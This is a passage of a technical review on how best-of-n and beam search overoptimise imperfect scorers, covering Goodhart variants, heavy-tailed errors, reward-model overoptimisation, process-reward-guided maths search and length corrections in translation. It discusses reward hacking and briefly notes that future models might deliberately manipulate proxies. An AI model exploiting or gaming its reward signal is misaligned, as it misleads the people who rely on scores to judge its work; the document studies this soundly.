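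The winner's curse is regressional Goodhart, where choosing by a noisy measure also selects for the noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure, but in their model a higher score still goes with higher quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, calls it the easiest kind of Goodhart to beat, because Bayes' rule shows how far to discount a high score. If quality and noise are both Gaussian with the same variance, the best estimate of quality is halfway between the score and the average. Discounting every candidate this way corrects the estimates of quality but leaves the ranking, and therefore the output, unchanged.

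The junk example is a case of extremal Goodhart, where selection reaches scores so extreme that the usual link between score and quality no longer holds. The link can fail because the scorer learned too simple a rule from ordinary cases, much as a straight line can fit the middle of a curve but miss its ends. It can also fail because the relationship itself changes beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The junk example is of this second kind, since scores track quality perfectly up to the score of the best good candidate and are misleading above it. *Embedded Agency* considers extremal Goodhart harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

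Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, such as a teacher raising students' grades directly, which breaks the link between grades and learning. Choosing among finished texts does not change any of them, so in this strict sense causal Goodhart cannot occur in best-of-n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the term more loosely. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to reward length, and choosing by its score then gives longer answers that are no better. The paper predicts that this will look much like regressional Goodhart in experiments.

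In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals exploits the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes its models as too weak for deliberate manipulation and warns that its results may not hold for models capable of it.

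### Rare but enormous errors

Purely random errors can also make a larger n harmful if a few of them are enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as true quality plus an error and examines how the average quality of candidates scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. The answer depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly the probability of an error shrinks as its size grows. In a heavy-tailed distribution, this probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so a single error can be far larger than all the others.

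Suppose a candidate's score is its quality plus an error. A candidate could score 10 with the average quality, 0, and an error of 10, or with a quality of 5 and an error of 5. If quality and error are both Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the second combination is about 70 billion times as likely, so a score of 10 is strong evidence of quality. If the error is heavy-tailed instead, a large error is the more likely explanation, and the score is only weak evidence of quality.

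For errors that are independent of quality, Kwa and colleagues prove that average quality grows without limit as the score threshold rises if the error has a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit. If the error's tail is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than that of quality, they prove that average quality instead returns to that of an unselected sample. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) similarly finds that Gaussian errors produce only a very weak form of Goodhart's law, while errors with a power-law tail thicker than the goal's make score and goal negatively correlated among the top scores.

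A variation on the junk example shows the difference between a random error and one that favours bad texts. Suppose half the candidates are good and the scorer normally ranks them above the bad half, but a glitch gives 1% of candidates a huge random bonus regardless of quality. The chance of a good output rises to 96% with 7 candidates, then falls to 68% with 100 and approaches 50%, the share of good candidates in the pool. In the junk example, the chance falls towards zero because only useless texts get the mistaken high scores.

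If the scorer's errors are independent of quality and have the same distribution for every candidate, higher quality never lowers a candidate's chance of getting the top score. The top-scoring candidate is therefore at least as good, on average, as one picked at random, however heavy the tail of the error distribution. Best-of-n can do worse than a single random sample only if the scorer's errors depend on quality.

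The available evidence suggests that heavy tails are not the main problem in reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, including Starling 7B-alpha. Its scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model were approximately normal, but its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. An automated search for high-scoring strings found no extreme scores. The highest was 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but do not prove them, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. In ordinary beam search, the score cannot have a heavy upper tail because a log-probability never exceeds 0.

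Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that quality fell as selection by a reward model got stronger. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because errors depend on quality, though they also say that the OpenAI reward models used in that work may have heavier tails than the open ones.

Choosing the top score from more candidates can lower true quality even when the scorer is right on average, if its scores are noisier for bad candidates. Suppose half the candidates are good, with quality 1 and score noise of standard deviation 0.5, and half are bad, with quality 0 and score noise of standard deviation 2. Among candidates that score above 1, 62% are good, but among those that score above 3, fewer than one in a thousand are. Best-of-100 would therefore almost always return a bad candidate.

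Kwa and colleagues make a related point with an example in which only middling candidates, with quality between −1 and 1, receive any noise. The highest scores then go to middling candidates, so average quality no longer grows without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the best of the middling candidates need the least luck.)

### A formula for the largest useful pool

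Dalal and colleagues use the winner's curse to predict when a wider search over reasoning steps stops helping. In their model, one of n candidates is correct, and its quality exceeds that of the others by Δ. Each score has independent Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, σ.

The correct candidate is a single draw, so its expected score equals its quality. The best wrong candidate benefits from being the luckiest of n − 1, and its expected score is about σ√(2 log(n − 1)) above its quality. The two expected scores are equal when

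Δ = σ√(2 log(n − 1))

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the largest useful pool:

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²)

The limit is about 2.1 candidates when Δ/σ is 0.5 and about 16 when Δ/σ is 2.33. With k² candidates for a beam of width k, these limits correspond to widths of 1 and 4. The limit grows very quickly with the scorer's accuracy, so Dalal and colleagues recommend improving the scorer before widening the beam.

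They say that search beyond this limit is expected to degrade performance. The model can be tested by calculating how often the correct candidate actually gets the top score:

| Δ/σ | Candidates | Compared with the limit | Correct one wins | Random pick from the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | at the limit | 64% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4 | above it | 39% | 25% |
| 2.33 | 16 | at the limit | 70% | 6% |
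| 2.33 | 100 | above it | 44% | 1% |

Choosing the top score beats a random pick in every row, including those above the limit. The success rate falls as the pool grows, with no special change at the limit. It falls because there is always exactly one correct candidate, so the share of correct candidates shrinks from 1/2 to 1/4 or from 1/16 to 1/100. At n = 1 the model has no wrong candidates, so its success rate is 100%.

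The formula gives the pool size at which the best of many wrong candidates is expected to outscore a lone correct one. It does not show that the search does worse than a single sample at that size. Real continuations are random draws, so doubling the pool should double the number of correct ones on average. With a fixed share of correct candidates and equal Gaussian noise, a larger pool never lowers the chance of choosing a correct one.

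Dalal and colleagues explain why their limit on beam width is conservative. They count a failure whenever any wrong candidate outscores the correct one, but a beam of width k loses the correct candidate only if at least k wrong ones outscore it. They also describe having only one correct candidate as the hardest case, because having several would improve the odds. The predicted width is therefore a lower bound on the safe width, and a wider search may still help. Their formal guarantee is also loose. For 16 candidates and Δ/σ = 2.33, it caps the chance of a wrong choice at 86%, while the actual chance is 30%.

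The assumption that good candidates make up a shrinking share may suit token-level beam search better. A wider beam adds continuations that a narrower beam ranked too low to keep, and Borgeaud and Emerson attributed some of the loss at large widths to worse candidates entering the beam. Adding mostly worse candidates can lower quality even when all scores are equally noisy. But equal and independent noise cannot explain why a step-level search would do worse than a single sample, as Dalal and colleagues report for two models with perplexity ranking.

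### How many times can quality turn?

Khalaf and colleagues allow any relationship between score and quality. They rank all the model's possible outputs by score and give each a position u between 0 (lowest) and 1 (highest). Let r(u) be the true reward, or quality, at position u. Best-of-n gives position u a weight of n × uⁿ⁻¹, so the expected quality is

f(n) = ∫ r(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1

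At n = 1, every position has equal weight. As n grows, the weight moves towards the top, and at n = 100 the top 1% of outputs has 63% of it. In the junk example, r(u) is 0 up to position 0.49, 1 from there to 0.99, and 0 above that, so the expected quality is again 0.99ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ. At large n, expected quality depends entirely on the quality of the highest-scoring outputs, even if they are very rare.

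Their main theorem states that, for any bounded and non-negative true reward, f(n) either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. They distinguish four regimes, according to how quality changes with score at the two ends of the ranking:

| Regime | Among the lowest scores, quality | Among the highest scores, quality | As n grows, expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | rises or stays level | rises or stays level | rises |
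| Reward hacking | rises | falls | rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | falls | rises | falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | falls or stays level | falls or stays level | falls |

The theorem that Khalaf and colleagues call the "inevitability of reward hacking" has four regimes. Only one has the typical rise and fall in quality. In another, quality declines from the start, and in the other two, a sufficiently large n improves it. A fall at large n is inevitable only if the highest-scoring outputs are worse than those just below them.

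The theorem also needs a stronger assumption than the paper gives. Suppose the highest-scoring 0.01% of outputs in the junk example are good. The chance of a good output then rises to 93% at n = 6, falls to about 5% near n = 460 and climbs back to 63% at n = 10,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof relies on a result about sign changes that holds for a fixed function, but applies it to a function that changes with n. The claim holds if quality has at most one peak or one dip along the score ranking.

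The quality of the lowest-scoring outputs is a weak guide to whether expected quality first rises or falls as n grows, because best-of-n starts at n = 1 with a single complete sample that can fall anywhere in the score ranking. Suppose quality climbs from 0 at the bottom of the ranking to 1 at the tenth percentile, then declines steadily to 0 at the top. Expected quality drops from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.37 at n = 2, although the table would classify this case as reward hacking with an initial rise.

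Khalaf and colleagues also deliberately made expected quality under best-of-n rise and then fall as n grew. They took 60,000 answers to one prompt and set the score equal to the true reward except in a top slice of the ranking, where the true reward fell as the score rose. The result confirms the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often real scorers have this fault, because the researchers built it into the scorer.

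### How much an imperfect scorer can cost

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, do not assume any particular pattern of errors. They take only the scorer's average squared error, ε², measured on random outputs from the model. They then compare best-of-n with a better way of answering the prompt, which stands for what the system could ideally achieve. Leaving out constant factors, its loss of quality compared with this ideal is at most

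R × C × log(R/ε) / n + √(n × ε²)

R is the highest possible reward. C measures coverage and is large when the model rarely produces the kind of answer the ideal would give. The first part of the bound falls as n grows, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an excellent answer. The second part rises with n because of errors in the score.

The rising part comes from the fact that best-of-n can make any given output at most n times as likely as it was before. The average squared error among selected outputs is therefore at most n × ε². In the junk example, suppose bad candidates score 0, good ones just under 1 and junk 1, while the true quality of junk is 0. Only junk has a sizeable error, and ε² is about 0.01. The square root of n × ε² limits the average quality lost to errors, to 0.24 at n = 6 and 1 at n = 100. The actual chances of returning junk are lower, at 0.06 and 0.63, but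 they also rise with n.

Balancing the two parts gives a best n proportional to (1/ε)^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. This grows much more slowly as the scorer improves than the formula from Dalal and colleagues does. Halving the error raises Huang and colleagues' best n by a factor of about 1.6. In Dalal and colleagues' formula, halving σ from a starting point of Δ/σ = 1.165 doubles that ratio to 2.33 and increases the pool from 3 candidates to 16. Dalal and colleagues assume that errors are Gaussian with the same spread for every candidate, whereas Huang and colleagues allow errors to be concentrated in a few rare outputs, the case in which a large n does the most harm.

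Huang and colleagues also prove that, for any ε up to 1/4 and any sufficiently large n, some combination of model, scorer and true reward makes best-of-n lose at least √(n × ε²), up to logarithmic factors. Their construction uses outputs that, much like junk, are improbable under the model and misjudged by the scorer. The theorem proves only that such cases exist. With a different scorer that has the same average error, best-of-n could still improve steadily as n grows.

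Average error is therefore not enough to choose a safe n. Huang and colleagues add that developers may be unable to find the n at which quality starts to fall, especially for an individual prompt. In the junk example, someone who inspected 50 random outputs would have a 61% chance of seeing no junk.

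## What happens when a reward model scores the beams?

Empty or copied text often scores highly under a language model's own probabilities. A reward model is trained on examples to score quality, so it need not give such text high scores, and using one to score the beams should remove the most obvious failures of a wide beam. But a reward model is still a proxy for quality, and a stronger search is more likely to return an output that the reward model overrates.

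### Best-of-n against a learned scorer

Dalal and colleagues describe best-of-n as beam search with a depth of one, because it scores only complete answers and never prunes partial ones.

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. Paying people to grade enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and treated its scores, called gold scores, as true quality. They used this gold model to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. A GPT-3 model then wrote n answers to each prompt, and a proxy chose one.

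The team measured the strength of selection by KL divergence, here the distance between the distribution of chosen answers and that of the original model. For best-of-n it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 0 for a single answer, 1.8 for 16 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and the average unselected answer scoring 0, the results fitted the curve

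gold score = d × (α − β × d)

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly further selection counteracts that rise. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to 0 at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at a KL divergence of 2, or about 19 candidates, the chosen answer would be no better than a random one at a KL divergence of 8, or about 8,100 candidates. On this curve, a developer who overshoots the best n by a factor of two or three loses little quality.

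Gao and colleagues chose this formula using pools of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for pools of up to 60,000. It must fail for large enough pools, because there it predicts a quality lower than that of the worst possible answer.

Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, and β fell smoothly as proxy size increased. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantial improvement, but going through the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. The size of the model that wrote the answers mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because its answers were better to begin with, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

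A limit on n that suits one reward model can therefore be wrong for another. For models optimised under a KL limit, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how that limit should depend on the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy, since both the height of the curve and its turning point must change with that number.

Gao and colleagues also trained the answering model against the proxy by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, though its peak gold score was higher. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation methods. The best-of-n curve therefore doesn't show which beam widths are safe. The paper lists beam search among the methods still to explore.

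The gold model also weakens the evidence because it has the same architecture as the proxies, so it may share errors with them that human judges would not make. No person confirmed that the answers beyond the peak were worse. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, for which its scores no longer track the gold scores.

### How a reward model guides a beam

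With a process reward model (PRM), the search can discard a bad solution before it is complete. Snell and colleagues tested this on 500 competition problems from MATH, a standard benchmark, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. Their search has a budget of N candidates and gives each surviving path M continuations:

1. Sample N possible first steps.
2. Score every candidate with the PRM.
3. Keep the N/M paths with the highest scores.
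4. Sample M next steps for each of these paths, which makes N candidates again, and go back to step 2.

With N = 16 and M = 4, the search keeps four paths and extends each in four ways. It stops when the solutions are complete or after 40 rounds. Snell and colleagues call M the beam width, although the search keeps N/M paths.

The search then has N finished solutions, some with the same final answer. It adds up the PRM scores for each answer and returns the answer with the highest total. An answer reached by three solutions that score 0.4 each would beat an answer reached by a single solution that scores 0.9. Adding the scores gives some protection against one overrated solution, unless the search has already filled the beam with versions of it.

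The source of the PRM's training data mattered. Snell and colleagues first tried a public set of GPT-4 solutions in which people had marked each step right or wrong. Even best-of-n could easily exploit a PRM trained on this set, probably because PaLM 2's solutions looked different from GPT-4's. They then trained a PRM on PaLM 2's own work. From each step of a solution, they had the model write several endings and recorded how often they reached the correct answer. The resulting score estimates how likely PaLM 2 is to succeed from that step.

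With small budgets, beam search was clearly more accurate than best-of-n. Its advantage shrank as the budget grew towards 256, and it often became the less accurate of the two. To see where the losses came from, Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by how often PaLM 2 solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-n did not. On the next two groups, beam search was consistently better than best-of-n. Neither method made much progress on the hardest group.

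Snell and colleagues suggest that the PRM is mostly right about easy problems, so searching harder mainly amplifies its few systematic mistakes. On more difficult problems, PaLM 2 rarely produces a correct solution on its own, and the PRM's guidance towards one helps more than its mistakes hurt.

Some of the outputs show what the PRM overrated. One problem involves converting between invented units called daps, yaps and baps. The step that reaches the right answer, 40 daps, scores 0.92. The solution then continues with harmless padding, such as "And we're done!" and restatements of the answer, most of which scores about 0.90. In other cases, the search returned solutions that were too short, with only one or two steps. Empty translations and repetitive loops look similar, although there the search scores text by probability.

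Snell and colleagues also tried lookahead search, which writes up to three further steps before scoring a candidate. It generally did worst for a given compute budget, which they cite as a sign that stronger optimisation exploits the PRM more. However, three steps of lookahead quadruple the compute needed per candidate, so the same budget covers only a quarter as many candidates, which could explain part of the lower accuracy.

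### When the scorer discards every correct path

A search can also fail because none of its finished solutions is correct. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) isolates this failure by measuring coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is correct. Coverage does not depend on which solution the system returns, so any drop in coverage must come from the search itself.

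They compared beam search with repeated sampling, which simply draws complete solutions and discards none. The beam search used either a PRM or an outcome value model, which estimates the chance that an unfinished solution will end in the right answer. At each step, it generated eight candidates for every path it would keep. The table gives the coverage of beam search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on the MATH benchmark:

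| Problems | Value model, 1 path | Value model, 32 paths | PRM, 1 path | PRM, 32 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

A single guided path was better than a single random solution in every row, but 32 guided paths were worse than 32 random solutions. The search had an advantage in this comparison because it generated about eight times as many steps for the same number of finished solutions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the PRM-guided search was more than 20 points ahead with one path, fell behind at 16 paths and was about 5 points behind at 32.

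As the number of paths grew, the search fell behind repeated sampling, but its coverage kept rising. Selection did not become stricter as the beam widened, because the search always kept one candidate in eight. Yu and colleagues also held the number of paths at eight and raised the number of candidates, so that the search kept a smaller share of them. Coverage then failed to improve, and in some settings it fell. "A wider beam" can mean either change, but the second is closer to increasing n in best-of-n.

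To find the cause, Yu and colleagues checked which unfinished solutions, or paths, could still succeed. They had the model complete each path 4 times for GSM8K and 16 times for MATH, and counted it as valid if any attempt reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches with the value model, at least one valid path was available at some step, but the search kept none. In the rest, the language model had produced no valid path to select. The labels are imperfect because a path that could succeed may fail in every attempt, and a path with a wrong step may reach the right answer by luck.

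These results seem to contradict Snell and colleagues' finding that search did the most harm on easy problems, but the two teams measured different things. Coverage gives repeated sampling credit for any correct solution it generates, even if no scorer could pick it out, while best-of-n has to pick one. On hard problems, a large random sample may contain a single correct solution that best-of-n would miss anyway, so beam search can have lower coverage than repeated sampling and still return the right answer more often than best-of-n. On easy problems, beam search and random sampling both almost always generate a correct solution, so their coverage differs little, but a biased scorer can still choose a wrong one.

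### One high score can take over the search

Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* (2024) reproduced Snell and colleagues' search with a small public model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 500 MATH problems. Beam search with a budget of 4 was as accurate as best-of-n with 16, and with 16 it matched best-of-n with 256. Beam search was more accurate overall, but on easy problems with large budgets it did worse than best-of-n and even worse than returning the most common answer.

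The team examined the search trees and found that a single high-scoring step could make the whole tree collapse onto one line of reasoning. With a budget of 64 and four continuations per path, for example, the search keeps 16 paths. If the continuations of one path outrank all others, that path has four descendants in the beam after one round and fills all 16 places after two. A token-level beam can fill up with near-copies of one opening in the same way, but there the opening wins because it is probable.

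Hugging Face's remedy, diverse verifier tree search, splits the same budget of 64 among 16 independent trees. Each tree samples four next steps, keeps only the one with the highest score, and repeats from there. An overrated step can still ruin its own tree, but it cannot push out the paths in the other 15. The drawback is that the search cannot shift candidates from hopeless trees to promising ones. In the tests, ordinary beam search did better with small budgets and the diverse version did better with large ones, mainly by improving results on easy and medium problems.

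Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, argue that the fault lies in treating the PRM's scores as exact. A beam search keeps a path that scores slightly higher than another and drops the other completely, even when the difference is smaller than the scorer's usual error. They use particle filtering, an established statistical method, to make the choice random. The method extends N paths by one step each, gives each path a weight w based on its PRM score, and then draws N paths with replacement. In each draw,

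chance of choosing a path = exp(w) / (sum of exp(w) over all paths)

Suppose four paths have scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0. Each draw picks the first path with a probability of 53%, the middle two with 20% each and the last with 7%. After four draws, the first path has about two copies on average, and the last still has a 26% chance of surviving. The drawback of drawing at random is a 5% chance of losing the best-scoring path.

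Puri and colleagues compare beam search to searching for the mode of a distribution that combines the language model with the process reward model (PRM). A small error in the PRM can create a false peak that changes the mode completely, but it affects a random sample much less. Junk strings in ordinary decoding likewise affect the mode much more than a random sample.

Puri and colleagues report that particle filtering has a scaling rate 4 to 16 times better than that of the deterministic searches on MATH and on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters became more accurate than GPT-4o using only four paths. Part of that success must come from the model's specialised training, so the comparison with other search methods is better evidence for particle filtering than the comparison with GPT-4o.

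But random choice does not guarantee variety. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) points out that PRMs are often overconfident, and that large differences between weights make particle filtering behave like a greedy search. If an overconfident PRM tripled the weights in the example to 6, 3, 3 and 0, the first path would have a 91% chance of being picked in each draw, and the chance that all four draws pick it would rise from 8% to 68%. The paper proposes entropic particle filtering, which aims to preserve variety during the search, and a look-ahead step that judges where a path is going. Together they did better than standard particle filtering at every budget tested.

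### The same search with two scorers

These studies differ in their models, budgets and search rules, so they cannot show how much depends on the scorer alone. Dalal and colleagues kept the search the same and changed only the scorer. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 5,975 questions, which included mathematics, medicine and logic. The beam width k ranged from 1 to 4, with k² candidates at each step. One scorer was the model's perplexity on its own reasoning, where lower was better. The other was Math-Shepherd, a publicly available PRM.

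The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over subjects and three repetitions, with standard errors:

| Model and scorer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, perplexity | 71.3 ± 1.0 | 71.1 ± 1.0 | 71.2 ± 1.1 | 71.4 ± 1.5 |
| Llama, perplexity | 59.7 ± 1.3 | 58.4 ± 1.5 | 58.5 ± 2.1 | 54.3 ± 3.4 |
| Mistral, perplexity | 42.4 ± 1.6 | 42.0 ± 1.7 | 41.0 ± 2.1 | 38.5 ± 2.7 |
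| Qwen, PRM | 71.7 ± 1.2 | 73.8 ± 1.3 | 73.9 ± 1.4 | 75.1 ± 1.3 |
| Llama, PRM | 59.2 ± 1.7 | 63.4 ± 1.8 | 64.7 ± 1.8 | 65.4 ± 2.4 |
| Mistral, PRM | 42.3 ± 2.7 | 50.8 ± 3.3 | 47.9 ± 3.6 | 51.2 ± 3.7 |

With perplexity as the scorer, searching among 16 candidates per step had no effect on Qwen's performance and seemed to harm that of the other two models. With the process reward model (PRM), all three models improved, by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

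If the results at different widths are independent, Llama's loss of 5.4 points is about 1.5 standard errors and Mistral's loss of 3.9 points is about 1.2, so either could be due to chance. The gains with the PRM are each about two standard errors. This evidence is stronger but not overwhelming, though it helps that all three models improved. The standard errors also include differences in difficulty between subjects, which are the same at every width. Comparing widths within each subject would remove that variation and might give a clearer answer.

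Dalal and colleagues also did not find a width at which the PRM stops helping. All three models did best at k = 4, the widest beam tested. The team went no wider because one repetition on one subject at that width took about a week on one graphics processor. Snell and colleagues saw signs of over-optimisation with budgets of up to 256 candidates, while a width of 4 here means only 16.

Dalal and colleagues present the results as confirming their formula for the largest useful pool of candidates. But they never measured the two quantities in it, the quality gap and the scorer's noise, which they say can't be observed directly. They inferred a limit of 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM from the same results that the formula is meant to explain. To really test the formula, researchers would need to estimate both quantities on one set of questions and use them to predict the best width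 on another.

The two scorers also differ in ways other than noise. Perplexity comes from the model that wrote the reasoning, while the PRM is a second model that adds what it learned from its own training. Dalal and colleagues also calculated perplexity over the question and all the steps so far, but used only the PRM's score for the latest step. Suppose the question and earlier steps have 300 tokens and the next step has 50. If one candidate step has an average log-probability 0.5 higher per token than another, the averages over the whole text differ by only 0.07. This dilution may explain some of perplexity's poor performance.

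To show how a wrong answer wins, the paper follows Mistral on one biology question. Among the 12 candidates at the second step, a path with the wrong answer, C, scored −3.0405, which was 0.009 higher than the −3.0496 for a path with the right answer, A. A beam with four places should normally have kept both paths, so the example shows how small the winning margin can be but does less to explain how the search lost the right answer.

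In 44.3% of 2,770 selections on the biology questions, the top two scores were less than 0.1 apart. Dalal and colleagues take this as a warning that the scorer cannot support a wider search, and recommend checking the margins in a small trial first. The check is easy to run because it needs no correct answers, but a small margin can also mean that the two best candidates are nearly identical, so choosing the wrong one does no harm.

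They also collected 25 cases in which a single sample was right and the beam of 4 was wrong, and the beam's path scored higher in all of them. This is weaker evidence of a faulty scorer than it appears, because a search that selects for high scores will usually outscore a random sample whether or not its answer is right. The comparison should also include cases in which the beam was right and the single sample was wrong.

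The problem also occurs in larger models. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) tested beam search on models including DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. For R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply once the beam size went above 2. Models without special training in reasoning showed a similar but milder decline, and the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B levelled off or fell. This is stronger evidence than the perplexity results of Dalal and colleagues that widening a beam can lower accuracy, but the accuracy curves alone don't show whether the cause is the scorer, a loss of variety or something else.

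### Overrated steps without a reward model

Overestimated scores can misdirect beam search even when the scorer is the language model itself. *Supervised Optimism Correction* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes token-level beam search in terms of reinforcement learning, where a Q-value is the total reward expected after taking an action. The paper treats the language model's logit for each possible next token, which is the token's raw score, as the Q-value of choosing that token. If Q is this value and V is the log of the sum of exp(Q) over all tokens, the log-probability of a token is Q − V.

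Beam search adds up these differences. If the reward comes only at the end of the text, the value of choosing a token should equal the value of the position it leads to, so each Q cancels the next V. The sum becomes

log-probability of the text so far = Q of the latest token − V of the starting point

All the candidates start from the same point, so the search would in effect rank them by the Q-value of their latest token. Training on demonstrations corrects this value only for situations the demonstrations cover. Elsewhere it can be far too high, and a search that keeps the highest-valued candidates will keep these overestimated ones.

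The cancellation holds only if the model's logits satisfy the rule linking one step to the next. Ordinary training does not enforce that rule, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The derivation therefore works better as an analogy with overestimation in reinforcement learning than as a description of what a particular model has learned.

Zhang and colleagues propose an extra training term that rewards a high V along the demonstrated solutions. The term directly raises each token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability, which makes the model more confident where it has good examples. Training with this term improved beam search results on three mathematics benchmarks for models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The improvement fits the account of overestimated steps, but the model's greater confidence in correct solutions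 might be enough to explain it.

Some theoretical work supports searching with the model's own probabilities. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses a search that ranks unfinished answers by token probabilities, estimated from sampled continuations, and uses a reward model only on complete responses. It concludes that beam search has a fundamental advantage over best-of-n in this setting. The reward model cannot discard a good solution halfway through, but success then depends on how well the probabilities rank unfinished answers. Dalal and colleagues found that perplexity did not help with this ranking in any of their three models, though their search also used perplexity to choose the final output.

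### Choosing translations by a quality metric

Translation systems can also use a learned scorer, returning the candidate that a neural quality metric, such as COMET, rates highest. A metric that compares each candidate with the source sentence should give a low score to an empty translation or one in the wrong language. But a system that selects by a metric will score well on that metric even if its translations have improved less than the score suggests.

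Suppose that the candidates' quality and the metric's errors are independent and Gaussian, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 16 candidates then has an average score of 2.50 but an average true quality of only 1.25, so grading the system with the same metric would show twice the real gain. A second metric with unrelated errors would show the correct gain on average. If the two metrics' errors had a correlation of 0.5, as might happen when both learned from similar human ratings, the second metric would show a gain of 1.87.

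Agreement between two neural metrics is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. BLEU is less likely to share their errors, but it measures only overlap in wording with reference translations, so a lower BLEU score does not prove that the gain is false. Human judges who do not know which system produced each translation give a better test. In this example they would still find an improvement, about half as large as the gain in the metric. If the metric's errors favoured a particular kind of bad translation, the judges might find no improvement.

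In the LLaMA-7B experiment by Yoshida and colleagues, which did not involve translation, people preferred the guided answers, but by a smaller margin than in the reward model's ratings. The two sets of comparisons may not match exactly.

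## What keeps a wider search from harming the output?

The simplest protection against the beam search curse is a narrow beam, but its width must be tuned for each system, and it misses the better translations that He and colleagues found among the lower-ranked candidates in wide beams. To use those translations safely, a system has to change the score or the way it picks the output. Cohen and Beck's ban on very improbable tokens and Yoshida and colleagues' junk classifier are two such changes.

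### Correcting the score for length

Length normalisation divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, written |y|:

score = log P(y | x) / |y|

A word reward adds a fixed bonus r for every token instead:

score = log P(y | x) + r × |y|

In the earlier example, an empty text with a probability of 0.001 beat a 20-token translation with a probability of 0.7 per token. Their log-probabilities are −6.91 and −7.13. Either length normalisation or a word reward of 0.1 puts the translation ahead. Length normalisation changes the scores to −6.91 and −0.36, while the word reward changes them to −6.81 and −5.13.

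Stahlberg and Byrne object that neither rule has any justification in probability theory, and that both often work at only one beam width unless they are retuned. A large word reward can also encourage padding. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018), in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*, used a reward of 1.3 for Chinese-to-English translation, and at that setting any token with a probability above about 27% raises the score. Their version therefore stops adding the reward once the text reaches an expected length, which is either a fixed multiple of the source length or a prediction from a small neural network.

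They also propose BP-Norm, which has no reward to tune. With L as the predicted length, it is

score = log P(y | x) / |y| + min(0, 1 − L / |y|)

The second term copies BLEU's penalty for short outputs. If the predicted length is 20 tokens, a candidate with 10 tokens loses one point, and a candidate with 20 or more loses nothing.

The table gives BLEU on the test set. The last column compares the output's length at the larger width with that of the human translations:

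| Method | Width about 15 | Width about 40 | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | 34.07 | 34.26 | 0.88 |
| Length normalisation, improved stopping rule | 35.00 | 35.14 | 0.91 |
| Capped word reward, fixed length ratio | 35.76 | 35.98 | 0.98 |
| BP-Norm | 35.84 | 36.22 | 0.99 |

Ordinary beam search scored 32.88 at a width of 5, with a relative length of 0.87. All four corrected scores still improved slightly between the two widths. But in Koehn and Knowles's tests, scores with normalisation began to decline only beyond widths of 30 to 50, so a test that ends at 40 cannot show that the decline has vanished.

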